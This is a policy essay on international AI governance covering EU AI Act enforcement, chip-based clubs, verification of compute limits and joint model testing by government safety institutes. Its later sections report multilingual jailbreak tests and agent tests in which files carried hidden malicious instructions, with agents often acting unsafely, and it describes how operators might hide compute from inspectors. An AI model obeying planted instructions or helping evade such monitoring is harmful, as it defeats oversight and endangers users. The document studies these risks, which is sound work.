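A fine of that size may not be enough by itself to make a developer comply. If the developer in the example has a turnover of 500, the maximum fine is 15, half the cost of compliance. Losing the European market as well would raise the total penalty to 55. The developer would then comply only if it thought its chance of receiving the full penalty was above about 55% (30 ÷ 55).

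The threat therefore depends on whether officials can detect violations. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A report by the policy group Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommends at least 160 supervisory staff for these models by 2030.

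Most leading developers have agreed to cooperate, at least on paper. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets them show they meet the Act's duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. SpaceXAI, which signed as xAI, accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and no leading Chinese developer is listed. About 26 companies signed at first, according to Kroet (2025), but all the large American signatories have stayed.

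Four of the five leading developers have thus accepted the safety chapter. This suggests that they want to stay in the European market, but it is weaker evidence that they have changed their behaviour. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories can also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

There is little evidence so far that the Act has changed AI products outside Europe. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI has explained how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. The code may have changed some of OpenAI's practices, but OpenAI was probably already doing much of what it recommends, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the code existed. The Act could still matter by making those practices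 harder to abandon. Any extra tests that developers run for the Commission also cover models they sell in other countries.

Europe's influence on other governments is just as hard to measure. Siegmann and Anderljung thought California might copy some European AI rules, and in September 2025 the state passed SB 53, which makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But California had debated a stricter bill a year earlier, so it might have acted without Europe's example.

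### What developers delayed or withheld

If European rules cost too much, developers will probably release fewer models in Europe or release them later. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) looked for this pattern in 375 language models released between June 2018 and May 2026 (Euronews, 2026). *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they found that 11% arrived late or never reached the EU, compared with 7% in Britain.

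Data protection law caused most of the regulatory delays. Britain kept much of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the text of the law can't fully explain the difference in delays between the two. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes it to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Uncertainty adds to the burden of compliance, because a developer may have to hold back a model that turns out to be legal.

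GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused delays. However, its study covers only the first ten months of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, before enforcement began.

Companies have withheld individual features from Europe while continuing to sell products there. In June 2026 Apple said it would not bring its new Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU and gave no date for a later release (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and kept selling the phones. Such delays may also be a bargaining tactic. When OpenAI launched a voice feature in Britain but not the EU in 2024, some experts suspected that technology companies were trying to pressure European lawmakers (Davies, 2024).

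The EU also had to wait three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). American policy may explain that delay better than European rules do, since the US government restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June.

The Commission has started to use its new powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, its AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August. By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to follow such requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The letter points out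 that the strictest duties rely on developers' own statements. Ordering an expensive change to a model already on sale would be a harder test for the Commission.

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose a club that puts pressure on governments as well as companies. Participating states would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries whose rules for civilian AI meet common standards. It would cover AI made by companies but leave out military and intelligence systems. The proposal works as follows:

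1. The members agree on minimum safety standards.
2. Each member writes the standards into its own law. Its regulator might license models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with over 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The IAIO checks each country's laws and how well it enforces them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

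Similarly, the American aviation regulator can stop a country's airlines from operating in the United States if that country doesn't meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization.

The import ban would give a club more influence than its own AI purchases do. Suppose the club's market is worth 25 to the developer, so it would rather leave than spend 30 on compliance. The developer also earns 10 from manufacturers outside the club that export to it. If those manufacturers would drop the developer's AI to keep their access to the club's market, leaving would cost the developer 35, and it would prefer to comply. But one company's compliance would not be enough, because its home state needs the certificate. The developer and the manufacturers would then have a reason to press their government to adopt the standards.

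The home state's cooperation therefore matters more than it does for the Brussels effect. But the home state's own regulator would inspect its developers, which makes it easier to protect their secrets. Small countries without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them.

The members might also make enforcement a condition of certification, so a country that kept importing uncertified AI products would lose its own certificate. Trager and colleagues think this would help because governments often leave punishing rule-breakers to others. They admit that the arrangement could break down if a few large markets left.

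It would also be hard to know which goods to ban. Customs officers can see where a plane comes from, but not which AI model helped to design a car. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Auditors could trace the AI used at each stage of production, but that would be expensive for products with hundreds of suppliers. A supplier could also easily hide its use of a banned model.

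### Chips for Peace

A club that controls chips can threaten a developer with the loss of chips as well as customers. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their position in the chip supply chain to support three commitments. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and stop non-members from undermining the agreement. Members that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

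Denying a developer chips affects its whole business, so making a separate version for the club wouldn't protect it. In the example, the developer would eventually risk most of its 100 in worldwide profit, not just the 40 it earns in the club. But the club would then need the states that can cut off chips, above all the United States, and could no longer replace one large market with another.

The benefits are meant to make the rules attractive to countries that would otherwise gain little from AI. They could include cash, computing capacity or subsidised access to models. O'Keefe warns that a country might take the benefits and then leave. Members could reduce this risk by offering access to models in their own data centres instead of giving away chips, because they can cut off that access.

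O'Keefe assumes that private companies will do most frontier development and that governments will regulate them in good faith. A government may be less strict with its own AI projects, or with a company it considers vital to national security. O'Keefe also leaves open whether China could join. China's efforts to build its own chip industry make that question more important, because the threat of losing foreign chips will weaken if those efforts succeed.

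### How three regions set drug standards

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) shows how a small club can set standards that spread around the world. Drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded it in 1990, when a company with a new medicine often had to repeat tests to satisfy each region's regulators.

The ICH wrote common guidelines for testing and manufacturing medicines, and later a common format for applications. Its guidelines have no legal force by themselves, so regulators adopt them into their own rules. Canada, Switzerland, Brazil, South Korea and China have since joined, and the ICH now has more than 20 members. Many countries that never joined also use its guidelines.

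The founders had several advantages. They accounted for most of the world's drug sales and were home to most of the large drug companies. Each already had a regulator that could keep a medicine off the market. The companies wanted common rules because clinical trials take years and cost a great deal to repeat. In Barrett's terms, agreeing on those rules was mostly a coordination problem.

If one founder had stayed out, the other two could still have agreed on common rules, but companies would have saved less because they would have had to run separate tests for the missing region.

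The nearest AI equivalent to the ICH would be a club led by the United States and the EU, which together accounted for more than half of the world's AI spending, according to a 2020 estimate that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. But the United States has no AI regulator comparable to its Food and Drug Administration. AI safety tests are also much newer than clinical trials, so an early agreement could lock in poor tests. The ICH saved companies money by replacing existing rules, but an AI club would impose many new costs, so industry would probably help it less.

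### Models the market can't reach

A developer can create serious risks with a model it never sells. It might lose control of the model while using it for its own research, or someone might steal it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Act mostly covers models that companies put on the European market, but developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

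A standards club could go further by barring a developer from selling any model in the club's market unless the developer also manages the risks of its internal models. This would work if the developer values that market more than the freedom to use its internal models as it likes. But a model that greatly speeds up AI research could be worth more to the developer than the whole European market. The club would then need help from the developer's home state or the state that hosts its data centre.

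Free open-weight models are another gap, because a sales ban can't stop people from copying a file. The club still has some influence over publishers with other business to lose. Meta has published several of its models and earns a lot from advertising in Europe, so it has a strong reason to avoid a fine based on worldwide turnover. A Chinese developer with few European customers has much less reason to worry about such a fine.

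The club can also forbid its own companies to use an unsafe open-weight model. This ban would keep the model out of hospitals and banks, but it wouldn't stop criminals from using it. If a model could help someone build a weapon, the only reliable protection is to prevent its publication, which usually requires the law of the developer's home state. A coalition that wants to prevent publication therefore needs the United States and China, for the same reason that a coalition seeking a pause does.

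### When the home state objects or regulates first

The developers' home state may resist foreign rules. According to Bertuzzi, the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code of practice. Brussels has also failed to persuade Trump to support a global agreement on AI, although Uuk reports that it hopes to make more progress with Congress after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

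A hostile home state could impose tariffs on the club's members or forbid its developers to share information with foreign regulators. If the home state's law bans what the club requires, a developer can't obey both and has to leave the club's market unless one of the governments backs down.

The club would also suffer if it shut out too many companies. Europe would lose fairly little by excluding one American developer, because the others would take over its customers. If it excluded all five leading developers, Europeans would have to rely on weaker models from Mistral and Chinese companies. A threat to exclude one company is therefore much more believable than a threat to exclude the whole American industry.

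The home state may instead regulate its developers itself. The club then needs a smaller market, because meeting its standards costs developers only the difference between the two sets of rules. If American law already required changes that cost 25 of the 30, a market worth a little more than 5 would be enough to get developers to make the remaining changes. American law could also cover internal and open-weight models that the club can't reach. If Washington later repealed its rules, a club with a market worth 40 would still give developers a reason to keep following the standards.

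## Verifying that members keep an agreement

A government that suspects a rival government of breaking an agreement can't demand its records the way a regulator can demand a company's. Agreements between rivals therefore depend on verification, which means checking each party's compliance by methods its rivals accept. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists claims that governments might want to check, including claims about how a developer trained a model, which safety tests it ran and how much compute it used.

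Each rival needs its own evidence that the other is complying. American inspectors might satisfy the US government that China has stopped training, but China would still need evidence about the United States. The coalition therefore needs the states under inspection, whoever controls the evidence, and inspectors or equipment that both sides trust. A state with no frontier developer can be necessary because it controls evidence or because both rivals trust it.

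Each rival must have enough evidence, from sources it believes, that every other rival is complying. Two rivals have to make two such judgements in total, while five have to make 20, since each must judge the other four. Verification therefore gets harder as more countries acquire frontier developers. A state is a necessary member if at least one rival would stay unconvinced without it, whatever the other members did.

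*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unilateral methods, such as spying and satellite images, which need nobody's permission, from cooperative ones, in which a state helps to prove its own compliance. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are calculating, so verifying limits on training requires cooperation.

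### Counting new chips

Chip factories are the easiest place to start because there are few of them. Inspectors could record each AI chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to a data centre. To do this, the coalition needs the chipmakers and their home states: Taiwan for TSMC, South Korea for Samsung, the United States for Intel, and China for SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors.

Memory makers can provide a second count of finished chips. If a chip uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory and the memory makers have sold 500,000 stacks for it, there should be about 100,000 finished chips. A much lower figure from the factory would suggest that somebody had hidden some chips. South Korea can therefore help check TSMC's records as well as Samsung's.

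Taiwan is a diplomatic problem because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not want to sign a treaty alongside it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has worked around this problem by inspecting facilities in Taiwan, which is not a member, under an agreement that includes the United States.

A 2026 report from the Institute for Progress recommends that the US Commerce Department use chipmakers' sales records to keep a registry of AI chips. A US-run registry would help American officials, but China would want to check it against the factories' own figures.

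### Finding existing chips

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start work immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could prove their location. A server would send the chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less shows that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could reply from somewhere else, so this method requires chips that resist tampering better than today's.

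Verifying an agreement requires every state that hosts a lot of chips to let inspectors in. IFP points out that both American and Chinese developers use large amounts of compute in third countries, and the White House says that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on rented chips in Thailand. Thailand has no frontier developer, but inspectors would have needed its permission to check that training run.

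Scher and Thiergart note that verification is easier when fewer governments have AI chips, and export controls help keep that number low. A coalition that rewards new members with data centres, as Plan A would, makes its own inspectors' job harder.

Finding undeclared chips is a job for police and intelligence agencies. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have coalition countries search for them using supply records, electricity consumption, informants and surprise inspections. Nobody has tested Plan A's forecast that the United States and China could find 98.5% of chips, and the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the undetected 1.5% would be 300,000, enough for a frontier project if one government controlled them all.

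### Checking what a data centre is running

Inspectors have to confirm that the operator's records are true and that they cover everything the chips did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks, because accurate records of most of the work can still omit a secret training run.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for only 6.9 million of them, the missing 300,000 would be enough, at full speed, to perform about 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. An operator could therefore reach the limit in a month by hiding about 4% of the data centre's capacity.

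Inspectors can check the records by re-running a random sample of the work on computers they trust. If they re-run one job in a thousand, they will probably miss a single false entry, but they have a 95% chance of catching an operator with 3,000 false entries. Power meters can also provide evidence of training, since chips training a model together tend to draw power in synchronised peaks. An operator might be able to disguise that pattern, though doing so would probably make the training less efficient.

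Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128 and allowing only slow connections between the groups. These connections could carry a model's answers to its users but would be too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but wouldn't have to see any code.

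Most of these checks need help from hardware makers, whose equipment has to report accurately, but rivals have little reason to trust each other's equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained backdoors, or hidden ways to control or spy on them. Nvidia denied the claims. The US government would be just as suspicious of a monitoring device from Huawei.

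Harack and colleagues suggest installing three devices, one made by each of the inspected state, the inspecting state and a credible third party, and raising an alarm if their readings disagree. The third maker's home state would take part in verification. Choosing that state may be hard, because the countries with the best chip industries outside China are mostly friendly to the United States. Power meters are simpler devices that many countries could make.

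Companies could start verification before governments agree on anything. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that frontier developers regularly report how they divide their compute between research and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that the basic version of this scheme is too easy to cheat for verifying a slowdown, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be accurate enough for the paper's example, in which a developer cuts its capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20%. A ban would require more accuracy, because 6% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents is about 100,000, enough for a frontier training run.

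### Detecting secret projects

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). A ban on research is especially difficult to verify because early experiments need little equipment. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster that small. Researchers usually need far more chips to confirm that an idea works in a large model, which gives inspectors a better chance of detecting the work.

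The paper lists 28 ways to detect or prevent banned research. For organisations that have declared themselves, Scher favours software that reviews their code and reports nothing except possible violations. Chip manufacturers and companies that make chip design software, such as Synopsys and Cadence, could watch for banned work on better chips. Whistleblowers and intelligence, both old methods, are the best ways to detect secret projects.

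Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and often a safe place to go. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for people who reveal secret AI projects, along with asylum for them and their families. The state that shelters them doesn't need an AI industry, and it may even be better if it has none, because the Chinese government could easily dismiss a Chinese engineer's account if the engineer were living under US protection.

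Projects with more people are easier to expose. If each person independently has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, a project with 100 people has a 63% chance of exposure, while one with ten people has a 10% chance. Relying on such reports becomes a serious weakness once AI systems can do most of the research, because a secret project then needs chips but hardly any people.

Intelligence agencies can find projects that nobody reports. American agencies share information with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which makes those countries useful to the United States. But a government often can't show others its evidence without revealing how it was collected. Intelligence therefore mainly convinces the state that collected it, and each rival needs its own intelligence or another source it trusts.

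A suspicion is of limited use if inspectors can't investigate it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever used this power. An AI agreement with the same rule could still depend on governments being willing to accuse one another.

### What is ready and what isn't

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, and that the layers together would cover one another's weaknesses.

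| Layer | How it works | Who has to help | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a record of their own work | Chip designers | Many existing chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record the data that chips exchange | Data centres and makers of trusted devices | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Meters estimate total activity, and trusted chips re-run samples | Data centres and makers of trusted devices | Technical problems remain unsolved |
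| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Employees and those who protect them | Loyal or frightened staff may stay silent |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | The inspected state | People may lie successfully |
| Intelligence | Agencies collect their own evidence | States with capable agencies | Other states can't easily check it |

The last three layers could provide some assurance with little preparation. A determined government could probably evade the first three until engineers have done much more work on them. Harack and colleagues likewise conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They expect verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even then.

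Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. Governments that wanted a pause sooner would have to accept very intrusive inspections or shut data centres down.

Governments can deter cheating by combining weak detection methods. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each have a 15% chance of exposing a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 39%. In Gan's model of a pause, cheating stops being worthwhile at 32%. But the methods might not fail independently, because a government that intimidates its researchers would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

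According to IFP, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification, even by some optimistic measures. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium that industry and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead together. The consortium would pay for prototypes, provide hardware for testing them and organise the construction of a data centre whose work outsiders could verify. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching those who cheat.

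IFP admits that American involvement could make foreign governments trust the technology less, but thinks speed matters more. That may be a mistake if the aim is an agreement with China, because Beijing would have to trust the technology too. Letting Chinese engineers examine the designs early might take extra time, but much less than starting again after Beijing rejects them.

### The test-ban network

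Verifying an agreement can depend on states that lack the technology it restricts, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows. The treaty's monitoring system consists of 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so at least 80 of the hosts have none. More than 300 of the facilities already operate, although the treaty has not taken effect.

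Geography determined where the stations had to go. The plan includes 170 stations that detect vibrations in the ground, 60 that detect very low-pitched sounds in the air, 11 that detect sounds in the oceans, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. Some of those 80 also detect radioactive gases. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon more than 7,000 kilometres away, which helped confirm that the explosion had been nuclear.

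Few of the 89 host states are individually necessary, since neighbouring stations can partly make up for one that closes. But the network would have large gaps if only the nuclear-armed states took part.

AI training produces nothing like the seismic waves that let distant stations detect a nuclear test, so an AI agreement would not need monitoring posts all over the world. It would need monitoring at factories and data centres, some of which are in states without frontier developers, such as Taiwan and Thailand. Investors can also build data centres in other countries, so the states needed as hosts could change within a few years.

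### How to inspect without revealing secrets

A data centre contains model weights, training methods, customers' data and possibly military work, so an inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also learn enough to help a rival. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is a particular problem for a pause, because inspections that leaked the leader's methods would help its rival catch up.

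In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying the similar problem of how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a nuclear warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so Norwegian inspectors could not see a warhead's design.

In a 2009 exercise, Britain and Norway swapped roles. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a weapon, and Britain played the inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. The two countries had jointly developed a detector with an information barrier. It measured the radiation inside a closed container, compared it with the expected pattern and showed only a green or red light.

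Norway contributed engineers and a realistic test of what an outsider would need to see, and it didn't need to know how to build a bomb. The exercise was easier than an inspection between enemies because Britain and Norway are allies and there was no real warhead to hide. A hostile inspector would worry that the host had rigged the light to turn green, and the host would worry that the detector was secretly recording the measurement. One solution is to build several identical detectors and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

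Harack and colleagues propose something comparable for AI, using a data centre in a neutral country:

1. The inspected state's data centre records its work and gives the inspecting state a digital fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the record contains, but it would no longer match if anyone changed the record.
2. The inspected state sends the records, in encrypted form, to the neutral data centre, where both sides have examined the hardware.
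3. Computers there confirm that the records match the fingerprints and run the inspecting state's tests on them.
4. Both states learn the result, and the neutral data centre deletes the records.

If software couldn't settle a dispute, a human assessor could look at the evidence and report only whether the inspected state had complied. The assessor would still remember the evidence, so they might have to accept a ban of several years on working for any government or leading AI company.

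Governments could begin building a neutral data centre now, but some of its security problems have no publicly known solution. Tests of a model's safety are also less certain than a radiation measurement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks (2026)* describes how inspectors under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty measured neutrons to tell one type of missile from another, and argues that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. A neutral data centre could therefore verify a developer's compute use more reliably than a model's safety.

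### Would great powers trust a neutral inspector?

There is a good case that members would rely on their own people to verify an agreement. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, each side could send its own inspectors up to 18 times a year and could not interfere with the other's spy satellites. No third country took part. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty also supports independent verification by the United States and China.

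Great powers sometimes ignore neutral inspectors, too. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. The inspectors were right, but the US government had already decided to trust its own intelligence.

National inspections can be interrupted. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, as relations between the United States and Russia got worse. The test-ban network kept working throughout. Its staff collect and analyse the data, but each member government decides for itself whether a nuclear test took place. This division of labour would also suit AI, since a rival could accept a neutral country's evidence without letting that country decide whether anyone had cheated.

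A neutral party is most valuable where each side would refuse to let the other in, as they probably would at a military data centre. But a particular neutral country is a necessary member only if the rivals can't agree on another. Harack and colleagues recommend several neutral data centres in different countries, so that no host could demand concessions by threatening to close its own. Each host would then have much less bargaining power than the Netherlands has as a supplier of lithography machines.

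American and Chinese inspectors could do ordinary chip counts in each other's data centres without neutral help. Each government would trust its own staff more than neutral inspectors, and counting chips reveals much less than examining a model. Even so, a permanent neutral staff could keep the cameras running if one side expelled the other's inspectors.

The two governments have only begun to talk about such choices. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the next exchange in a wider dialogue on AI was due by November. Neither arrangement lets anyone inspect a data centre. IFP wants the dialogue to cover verification technology and whether each country should audit the other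 directly or through a third party. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks. The countries could begin with a joint trial on a few hundred chips that hold no secrets, so that each side could try to cheat the verification equipment before relying on it for its security.

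## Testing AI models together

States can test AI models together to find out what the models can do and how safe they are, even if they have promised one another nothing. Shared evaluation is less demanding than verification, because nobody has to prove that a rival is keeping its promises. It requires access to the models, people who know how to test them, and users who trust the results.

Testing is mostly a "best effort" in Barrett's sense, meaning that one capable contributor can supply it for everyone, so the coalition can be small and most members are replaceable. In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute released Inspect, free software for running AI tests, which testers in other countries now use. No state has a veto unless it controls access to a model that the others want to test, and whether it does depends on how the developer has released the model.

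| Model | Who can test it | What the developer or its home state can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone with enough chips | Nothing |
| On sale, but with secret weights | Any customer | Deeper access, such as a version without safeguards |
| Not yet released | Testers whom the developer admits | All access |

Developers call a model closed if they keep its weights secret. Access is most valuable before release, when a bad test result can still delay the launch.

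### The network of government institutes

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. The narrower purpose probably made it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to stay. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hosted the meeting. Its parent agency, NIST (2026), says CAISI will keep advocating for US interests in the network.

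The network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). By then it had finished its first joint guidance, which explains how to choose tests, keep their settings comparable, get a model to perform at its best and record the results. Separately, Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems, Canada about what testers should publish, and France about what to test first when money is short.

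China has never been a member. Chinese research institutions formed their own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in early 2025.

### The joint tests

The network has published three joint testing exercises. The United States took no part in the second or the third.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages and gave them to two models with published weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Human reviewers found 85% of one model's answers acceptable and 74% of the other's. Most safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around them. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about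 half of the jailbreaks.

The third exercise (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*) tested agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment service. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions, or that a careless agent could carry out harmfully. The institutes then reviewed the agents' actions and judged whether each agent had acted safely.

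| Language | Scored by | Safe results, closed model | Safe results, open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore, with checks by others | 57% | 24% |
| French | France | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | Canada | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | South Korea | 40% | 20% |

With 156 tasks, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about 8 points, so most of the gaps between languages prove little. South Korea's comparison is more convincing because it paired the English and Korean results for each task. Agents passed in English and failed in Korean 50 times, and the reverse happened only nine times.

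Testers from states without frontier developers contributed new tasks and findings as well as translations. Kenya's testers wrote ten new fraud tasks, some of them involving M-Pesa, the mobile payment service that many Kenyans use. They also found that the open-weight model refused none of 29 malicious requests for sensitive information in Kiswahili. Canada's testers noticed that agents working in Farsi often failed to complete a crime because their tools broke down, which someone who saw only the scores could have mistaken for safe behavior. The testers expect these agents to become less safe as their Farsi improves.

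Local law can also matter. In the second exercise, the Canadians who reviewed the Cantonese answers pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was useless as a test of piracy in Canada because the poem's copyright had expired there.

Automated scoring can't yet replace human reviewers. The network used two other AI models to judge the agents' behaviour, and their judgments differed from the human reviewers' in 15–41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. The disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The coalition needs somebody who speaks Kiswahili, but that person could come from Tanzania instead of Kenya.

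Britain led a separate part of the exercise, which covered hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested another two open models on standard hacking challenges, while institutes including Kenya's and South Korea's studied the records of those tests. The models ran into faults in the test computers on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may understate their abilities.

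The institutes showed that they could work together, but they largely avoided the problem of access because five of the six main models in these two exercises were open.

### Who sees a model before release

Early access began with voluntary promises. At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, eight major developers agreed to let the British institute test their models before launch, but the institute then had trouble getting access to the models, according to The Logic, a Canadian news outlet. The American institute signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the American institute added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and updated the two older agreements.

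In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which developers can give the US government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. An early draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). Ten days after the order came a ban on foreigners using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objected that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments need in a shared crisis.

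The White House has not published the framework for carrying out the order. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models, which stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them. Certain "trusted partners" will also get early access, but it was unclear whether they would include any foreign government. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the US government would see the models before any partner did.

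Britain's access to American AI models soon proved insecure. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without giving it to the British institute, the first time the company had bypassed it. Later that month, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described reports that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. On 11 October, Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reported that the White House had reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models. Two days later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed sharing models with foreign governments as an unsettled question.

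Britain has one of the world's most experienced AI testing institutes and coordinates the network of institutes, but neither protected its access to American models. A coalition that wants to test American models before release needs the United States as a member. A developer's willingness to cooperate is not enough if Washington objects.

### What a state without access can do

A state that can't see unreleased models can still test models itself after their release, as the network did. It can also test models from its own developers. Canada's institute has an agreement with the Canadian company Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*.

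Kenya can also write tests for others to run. It could send its fraud tasks to the American institute, which could try them on an unreleased model and report the results. Kenyan banks would then have a warning before the model reached their customers. Developers can learn from such work too. The *Issue Brief on Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the Singapore-led testing as evidence that safeguards can weaken outside English.

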